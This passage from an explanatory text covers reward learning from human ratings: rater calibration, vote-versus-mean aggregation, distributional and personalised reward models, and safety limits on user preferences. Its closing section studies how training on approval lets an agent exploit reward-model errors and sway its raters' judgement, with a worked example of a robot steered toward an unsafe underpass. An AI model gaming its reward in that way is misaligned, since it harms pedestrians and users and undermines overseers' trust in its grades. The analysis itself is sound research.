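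Now suppose Ana and Ben use the scale the same way, but Ben graded three different trips from the robot's first week, when it kept hitting kerbs. His low grades are accurate, but standardising still turns them into −1.22, 1.22 and 0. The best of his trips, graded 3, therefore counts as much as Ana's 8 and more than her 6. Assigning trips to raters at random makes this mistake less likely, because over many grades all the raters see behaviour of similar quality.

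Engineers can also have raters share some of the trips, then estimate the raters' strictness and the trips' quality together. The many-facet Rasch model does this. In the version that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses for human and model raters,

log (P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c,

where P(c) is the probability of grade c, θ_i is the quality of item i, ρ_r is the severity of rater r, δ_d is how hard it is to score well on aspect d, and τ_c is the threshold between levels c and c + 1. If Ben grades lower than Ana on the trips they share, the model raises Ben's severity. If Ben's low grades are all for trips that other people also grade low, it lowers the quality of those trips instead. Without any shared trips to link the raters, the grades alone cannot separate the two explanations. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a many-facet model to ratings of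 hate speech, where a severe rater is one who needs stronger evidence before calling a comment hateful.

A single offset and scale may not describe how someone grades. *ReasonEdit* (2026) treats standardising as a poor fit for grades from 1 to 5 and instead starts from each grade's percentile among that rater's own grades. Percentiles can handle uneven steps between grades, but they would misjudge Ben's first-week trips in the same way. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, warn that corrections also fail when each rater gives only a few grades. They quote John Langford, who tried normalising reviewers' scores as a chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference and generally found it "significantly harmful".

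Even so, scores with unknown distortions can convey more than their order. Suppose a lenient reviewer would score the better of two papers 1.0 and the worse one 0.6, while a strict reviewer would score them 0.4 and 0.2. Each reviews one paper, assigned at random. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it receives the higher score, and the gap is 0.8. If the strict reviewer gets it, the worse paper receives the higher score, but the gap is only 0.2. A rule can use this difference by picking the higher-scored paper with a probability that grows with the gap. With a gap of g and a probability of (1 + g/(1 + g))/2, it picks the better paper about 57% of the time here. Wang and Shah prove that such a rule beats guessing however the reviewers distort their scores, as long as each gives better papers higher scores.

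### Pulling each rater towards the group

PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, deals with the shortage of grades per person. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from a reward model trained on everyone's choices and describes how each rater j turns its score r̂ into a grade:

grade = α_j × r̂ + β_j + error.

The offset β_j is higher for a generous rater, and the slope α_j is higher for one who spreads grades widely. Ordinary regression on a rater's own grades gives a first estimate of both. PEBS then pulls each estimate towards the group's:

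α_j = ω_j × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω_j) × (group's estimate), where ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j).

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and V_j is the error variance of this rater's estimated slope, which shrinks as the rater gives more grades. The offset has an equivalent formula. Suppose residents' offsets have a variance of 1 and the error in a single grade has a variance of 4. One resident's grades average 3 points below the group's for trips with the same r̂. After four grades, V_j is 4/4 = 1 and ω_j is one half, so PEBS estimates that the resident is 1.5 points stricter than the group. After 36 grades, ω_j is 0.9 and the estimate is 2.7 points.

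PEBS compares each grade with the reward model's score for the same behaviour, so it can avoid classing Ben as a strict rater. This depends on the reward model giving low scores to the bad first-week trips.

Raj tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language-model answers from 0 to 100. The test used 1,394 raters, who each gave between 6 and 144 scores. The table shows the error in predicting scores withheld from the method.

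| Calibration | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One offset and slope for everyone | 25.52 |
| Each rater's own estimates, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with a single calibration for everyone. Shrinking only the offsets reduced it by 7.46%, and the offsets still helped when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing whether a person tends to grade high or low. On a dataset of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.66%.

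With about three scores per person, PEBS did worse than the single calibration, but it did better from five scores onwards. The estimates without shrinkage needed 20 scores per person to match the single calibration. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Pulling estimates towards the group can erase real differences in unusual raters who have given few scores, so Raj recommends checking how the method treats minorities.

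Calibration leaves each person's ranking of answers unchanged as long as the slope is positive, and accuracy at predicting choices was 68.3% both with and without PEBS. Calibration also doesn't explain why people's slopes differ. A resident who gives every trip a 5 or a 6 may be avoiding the ends of the scale or may not care much what the robot does. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in people's values rather than to noise. If Raj is right, dividing by the slope to put grades on a common scale would also remove differences in how much people care.

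### A majority against a mean

Suppose the robot can reach the far side of the neighbourhood by two routes. Route A is slightly quicker but runs along a narrow lane where forty of the hundred residents live.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 residents grade it | 6 | 5 |
| 40 residents grade it | 1 | 9 |
| Mean grade | 4.0 | 6.6 |

Residents prefer route A to route B by 60 to 40, but B has the higher mean grade. Standardising each resident's two grades gives +1 to the route they prefer and −1 to the other, so A's mean becomes 0.2 and B's −0.2. With this correction, which also reconciled Ana's and Ben's grades, comparing the means gives the same result as a majority vote.

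*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar conflict over a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Leaving the grants out makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

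### The argument for averaging

Route B is the better choice if the robot should do the most good in total, counting everyone equally. The forty residents gain 8 points each from B and the other sixty lose 1 each, so the gains total 320 points and the losses 60. A defender of majority rule would reply that each person should have one vote, however much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

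Egalitarians object that a total ignores how the benefits are distributed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's values instead of adding them favours the first answer, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Among the robot's routes, the mean favours B, and an egalitarian would too, because nobody grades it below 5.

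The argument also assumes that grades measure how good a route is for each person, and that a point is worth the same to everyone. Nobody can check this from the grades alone. But the conclusion does not always require points to be worth exactly the same. Route B remains better in total unless a point from the sixty is worth more than 5.3 times a point from the forty. If the forty had graded A 4 and B 6, their preference for B would total 80 points against the sixty's 60 for A, and a modest difference in what a point is worth would reverse the result.

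Money is a more familiar unit. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked people how much they would pay to replace one language-model answer with a better one. They collected more than 25,000 amounts from five people, who reported that naming an amount took only 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing between the answers. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, although the second model had no amounts in its training data.

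A poor resident gives up more by spending a dollar than a rich one does. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which corrects for wealth only if everyone has about as much at stake overall. The forty residents on the lane have more at stake, so the division would shrink a real difference between them and the other residents. Whitfill and Slocum designed the method to learn one developer's preferences, where this problem is less serious. Also, people stated what they would pay but didn't have to pay it.

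### Exaggeration

Averaging works as intended only if people grade honestly. If 29 of the 60 residents who prefer route A change their grades to 10 for A and 0 for B, A has the higher mean. If all 100 residents give their preferred route 10 and the other 0, A averages 6 and B averages 4, the same split as the vote. The mean then doesn't measure how much people care, which was the reason for using it.

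A majority vote between two routes gives nobody a reason to lie. With more options, guaranteeing honesty can lower the average return. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that with k raters, any method under which no rater can ever gain by misreporting achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average return in the worst case. Their proof uses a theorem from voting theory that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

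Methods without this guarantee can also fail badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single rater ruins the policy for everyone by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. They propose estimating each person's reward weights separately and taking the median of each weight, with an allowance for uncertainty. One person's exaggeration can move the median no further than a neighbouring value, so with enough data raters have little incentive to lie. The guarantee requires that the agent can vary each feature independently. A robot that has to slow down to give people more room does not meet this requirement, because its speed and its distance from people are linked.

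Medians also don't reflect how low the forty residents graded route A, which is what made their case strong. If the robot used the median grade for each route, A would get 6 and B would get 5, whether the forty had given A a 1 or a 4.

### Pooled choices as a Borda count

Most reward learning combines people's choices between options instead of their grades. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to many people's choices ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to another option drawn at random.

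Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each option any score, the learned rewards rank the options in Borda order, which is the order of their win rates averaged over opponents. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals the actual one, and an option with a higher reward has a higher predicted average.

With only routes A and B, the Borda winner is A. Adding route C, which is the same as B but takes a minute longer, gives everyone an option they like slightly less than B.

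| Route | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Route B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A slightly worse copy of A would have increased A's lead instead. The learned reward therefore depends on which options the engineers compare. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers that are similar to others, but someone still has to define when two answers count as similar.

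Developers often keep only the majority verdict on each pair before training. The learned reward then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise contests each option wins. Route A wins both its contests, so it would come first again.

Choices also don't show how much people care. If the forty residents had graded A 5 and B 6, they would have made the same choice between the two routes, but A would have had the higher mean, 5.6 to 5.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of the means from pooled choices, even with unlimited data. Least-squares regression on people's true values does recover the means. If people's disagreement is random variation of the same kind for every option, pooled choices normally give the same order as the means. The two orders can differ when a minority has much more at stake on some options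 than on others.

### Several ratings of the same answer

Datasets with several ratings per item show how often people disagree, but their makers may have removed much of the disagreement. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of language-model answers that about 1,000 people rated on five-level scales. Three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, then dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose ratings still differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.47 in the early ratings to 0.79. Clearer instructions and the removal of careless raters account for some of the rise, but the filter also deleted the answers on which people disagreed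 most.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual ratings, including those for the deleted samples. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed them and found that helpfulness ratings spanned at least two points on the 0-to-4 scale for 43.49% of examples. For 24.34%, raters gave both low and high ratings.

Chance could produce much of this spread. Suppose everyone agrees that an answer deserves a 2, but each rater is off by one point half the time, equally often too high or too low. The grades from three raters would span two points in 28% of cases, and those from five raters in 56%. The range alone is therefore not enough to distinguish careless rating from real disagreement.

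Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the answers themselves. They collected pairs for which raters preferred different answers, leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The collected pairs made up 24% of *HelpSteer2* and 39% of a second dataset, MultiPref. Three of the researchers then read 50 such pairs from each dataset and assigned causes, often several to a pair. In *HelpSteer2*, they linked 44% of the disagreements to length, 32% to formatting, 24% to errors in the answers and 22% to ambiguous requests. The researchers inferred these causes without asking the raters, and agreed with one another only moderately. Still, the results suggest that carelessness does not explain most disagreement.

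Reward models usually don't reflect disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models scored two answers about as far apart when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label did not solve the problem.

### Predicting a spread of grades

A distributional reward model predicts how grades for a behaviour vary between people, instead of a single number. The simplest version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues train it on choices, using

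P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ keeps the predicted choice close to even, so the model can express that people are divided. Their other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed values.

In 2023, they tested both versions on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm, without labeling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. With the fixed-value version, scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues later trained distributional models on all the raters' labels. These models were better than standard ones at distinguishing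 pairs that divided the raters from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A single bell curve describes grades poorly when the graders split into two camps. Route B's grades have a mean of 6.6 and a standard deviation of about 2, so the curve would peak between 6 and 7, though nobody gave a grade in that range. Wang, He and colleagues avoid assuming a bell curve by using a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a possible grade step by step. Repeating the process gives a sample of grades that can have several peaks.

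For helpfulness in *HelpSteer2*, the diffusion model's sampled grades were closer to people's grades than the same fixed distribution for every answer, with an average distance of 0.80 points compared with 1.03. For correctness, the model was better on this measure but slightly worse on two others. It correctly predicted separate clusters of grades for 63% of the answers that had both low and high human ratings, but wrongly predicted them for 38% of the answers whose ratings differed by at most one point.

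A system that has a distribution of grades can avoid options that some people would hate. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses choosing the answer with the highest μ − λσ, where μ is the mean grade, σ is the standard deviation, and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose everyone grades a third route 6. At λ = 0.4, route B scores 6.6 − 0.4 × 1.96 = 5.8, so the system chooses the third route, which scores 6 and which nobody dislikes.

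But this penalty also counts enthusiasm against an option. At λ = 1, route B scores 4.6. If the forty residents lowered their grades for B from 9 to 5, its score would rise to 5, because everyone would then agree. The main rule in *DARC* avoids this by using

V = −(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × grade)),

which gives low grades extra weight but never falls when someone raises a grade. At β = 1, route B scores 5.5 with the forty 9s and 5 without them, and the third route still wins with 6. Zou and colleagues rarely have several human grades for every candidate answer, so in practice they estimate disagreement from how a reward model's scores change under small alterations. The choice of β, like the choice between a mean and a vote, is a decision about how much protection the least satisfied people should get.

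### More than one acceptable answer

People can choose different answers without objecting to each other's choice. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. One person may date it to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Training a reward model to prefer one date would discard an answer that is right in another sense.

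Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer acceptable or not, without having to pick a winner. For 79% of prompts, more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three people.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but not that they do so for cultural or historical reasons. The paper's evidence for those reasons is participants' written explanations, some of which give coherent local or practical reasons in favor of rejected answers.

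Separate ratings can show that people would tolerate an option they don't prefer, which a forced choice hides. The sixty residents who prefer route A gave route B a 5, only one point less, but a vote counts them as opposed to B. If a grade of 5 or more means "acceptable", all hundred residents accept route B, and forty reject route A.

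## Capturing one person's preferences

A robot that serves one person at a time can learn that person's own reward rather than a compromise between residents. Copying how the person does the task can miss what they want from the robot, because people often want an automated car to drive more defensively than they do.

### Driving and being driven

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile track with lane changes, junctions and turns. In a later session they rode in four automated cars, one with an aggressive style, one with a defensive style, one with another participant's style and one with their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that people would not recognise their own driving. Participants rated each car on four driving tasks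 using a seven-point scale. The researchers used measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions to calculate how defensive each style was.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the preferred styles were more defensive on average (p = 0.012). The test counted one person's choices on different tasks as independent, so the p-value is probably too low. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one lane-changing task people preferred a style slightly more aggressive than their own. One participant complained that the car had left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own driving.

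On each task, 80 to 93% of participants preferred the car they thought drove most like them, but 46 to 67% failed to identify their own driving. The style people preferred correlated strongly with the style they believed was theirs (0.86), but that belief correlated only weakly with how they drove (0.40). Some participants may have assumed that a ride they liked resembled their own driving.

Later evidence is mixed. FAU's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a survey in which most people wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, cite studies on both sides and consider the question open. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, still assume that users expect a car to match their own habits.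 In *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), 50 people compared a car matched to a driver's style with a baseline car, and 76% preferred the matched car on one route and 72% on another. The study did not test a more defensive version of the matched car, which Basu and colleagues' results would favour.

Grades avoid the problem because the person judges the ride itself. The difficulty is that one person gives few of them.

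### A separate reward for each person

The simplest method fits a reward model to one user's grades and ignores everyone else's. For user u, it chooses the parameters

θ_u = argmin Σ loss(c_u(τ), R_θ(τ)), summed over the trajectories τ that u has graded,

where c_u(τ) is the user's grade and R_θ(τ) is the predicted return. Any of the losses for ratings will do, and a similar formula works for comparisons.

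This method can capture any preference that the reward model can represent, but it has to learn each user's preferences from scratch, which can require more comparisons than most customers would make for a delivery robot. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues asked each of 15 people to compare 100 pairs of simulated drives, and then 75 more pairs to test the result.

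Some robots can only be personalized using the user's own feedback. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes fitting the gait of a lower-body exoskeleton to its wearer by combining ratings with comparisons. The wearer has to walk in the device to give each answer, so the algorithm selects the gaits for which feedback is expected to be most informative.

### Shared rewards and personal weights

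People's tastes differ, but often along the same few lines. LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, uses this to learn from many people at once. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, model the reward of user i as

reward_i(x) = w_i · R(x) = w_i1 × R_1(x) + … + w_iK × R_K(x).

All users share the K basis reward functions, R_1 to R_K, and differ only in their weights w_i, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. The algorithm learns the basis functions and the weights together from many users' choices. For a new user, it keeps the basis functions fixed and fits only the weights.

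The delivery robot's reward already has this form if we take speed and clearance as the basis. Suppose the weight on speed, w1, is 0.8 for Mia, who is often in a hurry, and 0.2 for Omar, who walks with a stick. The table shows the value of the three trips under Mia's reward, Omar's reward, and a single reward with the average weight.

| | Trip A (fast, close) | Trip B (moderate) | Trip C (slow, distant) |
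|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Omar | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Shared reward, w1 = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The shared reward picks trip B, which is neither person's favourite. Personal weights give Mia trip A and Omar trip C.

A third resident, Nora, signs up. Suppose her ratings out of 10 are ten times the reward, although in practice the system would first have to estimate how she uses the scale. If she gives trip A a 7, then 0.2 + 0.7·w1 = 0.7, so w1 is about 0.71. A rating of trip B would not have helped estimate w1, because that trip's reward is 0.6 whatever the weight. If Nora's ratings are typically off by one point, the estimate is off by about 0.14, and averaging four ratings of trips like A halves the error to 0.07. With K basis rewards there are K − 1 unknown weights, so she would have to rate at least that many suitably different trips.

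LoRe's published results come from choices between language-model answers. On the PRISM dataset, Bose and colleagues learned the basis from 643 people and tested it on 643 others, using an average of fewer than four examples per new person. LoRe predicted the new people's choices with 71% accuracy, compared with 61% for one shared reward. On a dataset of summaries, the gain was smaller (66.7% compared with 64.3%), even with 50 examples per new person. LoRe reached 93% with nine examples on a third dataset, but its users were simulated as weighted mixtures of ten reward models, the same structure LoRe assumes.

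### When the basis lacks what a person cares about

Priya works nights and cares only about noise, which the robot's basis leaves out. She gives trip A an 8 because it happened to be quiet, and trip C a 3 because it rattled over cobbles. Both ratings fit w1 = 0.86 perfectly, so the system infers that Priya strongly prefers speed. It then sends the robot past her window on another fast, close trip and predicts an 8, but this trip goes over the cobbles and she gives it a 2.

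More ratings do not solve this. If half of the fast trips are quiet and get an 8 while the other half are noisy and get a 2, their average is 5, which implies w1 = 0.43. The robot learns a moderate weight for speed and is still as likely as before to wake her. However, the large, persistent errors show that something is missing, as with the spilled coffee earlier.

Katz and colleagues measured how much an incomplete set of features worsens predictions of a person's choices. They began with four features that engineers had written by hand: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Adding one feature that a neural network learned from each person's answers improved predictions for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose choices the original features predicted best.

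A basis can also contain the right features and still fail to represent some users. LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so it cannot represent a user who dislikes something that a basis reward favours, unless another basis reward favours the opposite. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) allows negative weights. A person with unusual tastes is still at a disadvantage, because the algorithm learns the basis from other people.

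### Inferring a hidden variable

Variational preference learning represents a user by a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers inferred from a few of their answers. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the reward r(s, z) depends on both the situation s and the user's z. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns these rewards into P(answer | z), the probability of each choice the user makes.

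Nobody observes z. A neural network called an encoder reads a person's answers and produces q(z | answers), a bell-shaped distribution over the values z might have. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward together to maximise

average of log P(answer | z) − KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z)).

The first part measures how well z predicts the person's choices, averaged over values of z drawn from q. The second penalizes moving q away from p(z), the distribution assumed before the person has answered anything. A handful of answers therefore shifts q only if the shift improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The reward does not have to be a weighted sum, so the method can represent tastes that combine in more complicated ways than LoRe allows.

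The agent's policy also takes z as an input, so a new user does not require new training. But the learned rewards had very different scales for different users, which made it hard to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that situation to others in the data. This is a Borda score for a single person, and it lies between 0 and 1.

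In a simulated maze, users wanted the agent to go to different places. A single shared reward averaged their preferences and led the agent to the wrong place, while the method with a hidden variable usually led it to each user's goal. The method also worked for a robot arm placing a box and a mobile robot putting away a bowl. Choosing the most informative questions gave the same performance with half as many answers.

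All of these users were simulated. In a test on language-model answers, one user cared about helpfulness and another about honesty. The method predicted their choices with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for a shared reward, but the researchers had removed the pairs on which the users agreed, which a shared reward would have handled well. Bose and colleagues, a rival team, ran their own version of the method on PRISM's real users. It reached only 58% accuracy for new people, slightly below the shared reward's 61%, and the inferred variable barely changed as a person gave more answers. However, real people with three or four answers each are a much harder test than two simulated users with opposite aims.

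### Personal driving styles

Much of the work on personal rewards for robots has been on driving. In *Research on a Personalized Decision Control Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a simulated car first learned to drive from a hand-written reward. Two people then judged its trajectories. One preferred to drive as fast as was safe, while the other preferred to keep a distance and avoid overtaking. The algorithm records only which of two trajectories was better, or a tie, although the paper refers to scoring. A reward model for each person then replaced the hand-written reward for further training.

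The two cars developed different styles. When a pedestrian stepped out, the cautious person's car stopped, while the other slowed down and steered around the pedestrian. The faster car also had more collisions, although the paper concludes that the method ensures safety. The person whose feedback trained it wanted speed only where it was safe, so the collisions probably reflect a fault in the learned reward rather than that person's wishes. The personal reward models lacked the original reward's explicit penalty of 10 for a collision or for running a red light.

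In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to drive in an "aggressive" style. Their method, TrajHF, rewards the planner for staying close to the path a human driver took in the same scene. To find scenes in which style matters, they looked for moments when drivers had taken over from an automated system, for example because it was too conservative. Five annotators compared the new planner with the original on 199 clips, which the researchers had picked from those where the original clearly missed the style. The annotators judged that the new planner matched the style at least as well as the original in 75% of cases. TrajHF learned a style that annotators had labelled, so it does not capture any one person's preferences.

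Schwager and colleagues, most of them at Porsche, adapted a cruise control to individual drivers from their corrections on a fixed route. If the driver presses a pedal, the system shifts that correction slightly earlier to allow for reaction time, then sets

new speed = (current speed + driver's speed) / 2

before smoothing the result. If the car plans 50 km/h in a bend and the driver speeds up to 60, it plans 55 on the next trip. If the driver still wants 60, it plans 57.5 after that. The averaging guards against overreaction, and the driver decides when to stop correcting. In a simulator study with 43 people, satisfaction rose significantly and drivers intervened less often. The participants were regular users of driver assistance, so newcomers might react differently.

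### How well reward models predict individuals

The largest test uses language models. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, collected 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

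Gemini 3 Flash itself achieved the best result, 75.9%, on questions about lifestyle. Four methods designed for personalisation, including variational preference learning but not LoRe, scored between 49% and 68%. They were at a disadvantage because the benchmark has only one question per user, while such methods normally learn from several answers by the same person.

Even the 75.9% overstates how well the best model captures individual preferences, because the model was not given the user's history. Ma and colleagues suggest that it did better than chance because personal criteria overlap with what most people like. The answers that did not follow the criteria were also somewhat less helpful in general. People rated them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others.

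Giving the reward models a user's past questions made them less accurate. Having another model first turn that history into a list of likely criteria worked better, and often made the reward models more accurate than they were without any history. A fairly small language model given the user's actual criteria agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the pairs. Working out what a person wants is therefore harder than judging an answer against a known list of criteria.

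### Moods and changing tastes

Suppose Mia wants the robot to deliver quickly on workdays but to be slow and considerate at weekends. Fitting one weight to all her grades averages these two preferences, which repeats the mistake of averaging her with Omar, and the resulting robot suits neither kind of day. The reward has to depend on the occasion as well as the person.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, separate habits from passing wishes. Their system learns a description of each driver from 30 people who drove 20 simulated scenarios, and it also responds to remarks such as "I'm late for work". For each instruction and scene, a language model proposes the weights in

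reward = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort,

along with a preferred speed and limits on braking and steering. In user studies, people could recognise the resulting behaviour as a particular driver's style. That is not the same as wanting to be driven that way, as Basu and colleagues' passengers showed.

Other methods learn how a person's preferences change. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu models a person as having several rewards, with parameters that govern how the preference shifts with the surroundings. Bıyık describes a series of questions in which each scenario depends on what the person chose in the previous one.

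A lasting change in a person's preferences requires newer grades. Freedman's method keeps the basis and refits only the weights, and she cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a user's weights. She designed it for the changing values of a society and tested it on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, but the same step could update one person's reward. The engineer must still decide how many past ratings to use. If the robot uses only Nora's last four, it adapts quickly, but her weight is uncertain by 0.07. With her last 64, the uncertainty falls to about 0.02, but the robot may spend weeks acting on a preference she no longer has.

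### Preferences that put people at risk

A personal reward reflects the grades of the passenger or customer, but not those of the people the robot passes. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the retrained planner crosses into the opposite lane to get around vulnerable road users while a car is approaching. The path matched the style, which is what the annotators were asked to judge.

Small adjustments can raise the same problem. One driver in the data Schwager and colleagues used wanted later and smoother braking before a lower speed limit. The original system reached the new limit exactly at the sign, so braking later and more gently would mean passing the sign too fast.

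The user may also be unable to judge the danger. Suppose a shortcut gives the delivery robot a one-in-a-thousand chance per trip of injuring someone. After 100 trips, there is about a 90% chance that nobody has been hurt and the customer has graded 100 prompt deliveries "good". These grades are honest but contain almost no information about the risk. Simulated rides can also mislead. Basu and colleagues warn that their simulator did not move, which may have weakened people's sense of speed.

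### Who should set the limits

The argument for letting users decide is strongest where the consequences fall on them. How gently a car brakes matters mostly to its passenger, and an engineer is no better placed to know how gently it should brake. Poddar and colleagues object that small groups of researchers choose the values of today's AI systems, which leaves people with other values badly served. Refusing to learn a preference may not stop people from acting on it, since a driver who finds the car too slow can press the accelerator.

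A driver decides to press the pedal while looking at the road, but an agent's learned habit repeats that decision automatically, even when a child is standing at the kerb. Pedestrians have not agreed to the risk, and the user's grades don't reflect their interests. This justifies limiting danger to others, however sincere the user's preference is. Danger to the user alone is a harder case. An informed adult may reasonably accept some risk for a faster trip, but a good grade is not informed consent if the user has never seen the risk.

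A limit is more reliable as a separate rule than as one more term in the reward:

maximise w_u · R(τ), subject to risk to others(τ) ≤ limit.

Requiring the delivery robot to keep a clearance of at least 0.4 rules out trip A. Mia then gets trip B, worth 0.60 to her instead of 0.76, while Omar still gets trip C. In a weighted sum, by contrast, a strong enough preference for speed can outweigh safety. *Drive My Way* even lets the instruction change the minimum time to collision that counts as safe. If most passengers want to be driven more defensively than they drive, strict limits should frustrate fewer of them than their own driving suggests.

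*RESPOND* (2025) applies a limit of this kind to a driving agent based on a language model. A user can correct an action, for instance by choosing "accelerate" when the agent proposed staying in lane, and the agent stores the correction as a personal rule. These rules take priority only while the agent's estimate of the overall risk is below 0.75. The protection depends on that estimate. If the agent fails to detect a pedestrian, it will treat the situation as safe enough to apply the user's preference.

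## What goes wrong when an agent is trained on approval

An agent trained on grades learns to get good grades. Early in training, this usually improves its behaviour, but further training can raise the grades while the behaviour gets worse. The reward model may overrate behaviour that nobody has graded. The person giving the grades may miss part of what happened, or may enjoy something that harms them. The agent may also influence that person's judgement. New grades help correct the reward model's errors, but they can make the other problems worse.

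### Why training finds the errors

Suppose the delivery robot's reward model is right on average. Each trip's learned score is its true value plus an error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a trip picked at random, the model is as likely to score too low as too high. But the robot looks for the trip with the highest score, and a trip can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this situation. When both averages are zero, it is

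expected true value = learned score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

The best-scoring of 100 trips scores about 3.5 on average, but its true value averages only half that, about 1.8. The robot does worse than the reward model predicts, though it still gains by searching through more trips.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. They can come from missing features, a wrong rater model, or a gap in the recordings. Suppose one trip in a thousand goes through an underpass too dark for the recordings to show people. The reward model gives these trips a score of 8, but their true value is −3 because the robot brushes past pedestrians.

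| Trips the robot chooses from | Chance that one uses the underpass | Average learned score of the chosen trip | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.7 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.0 | −3.0 |

The learned score keeps rising, while the true value rises and then falls. An engineer who checked the reward model on 100 random trips would miss the underpass nine times out of ten. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so its effect is similar to listing trips and picking a high-scoring one.

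### Measuring over-optimisation

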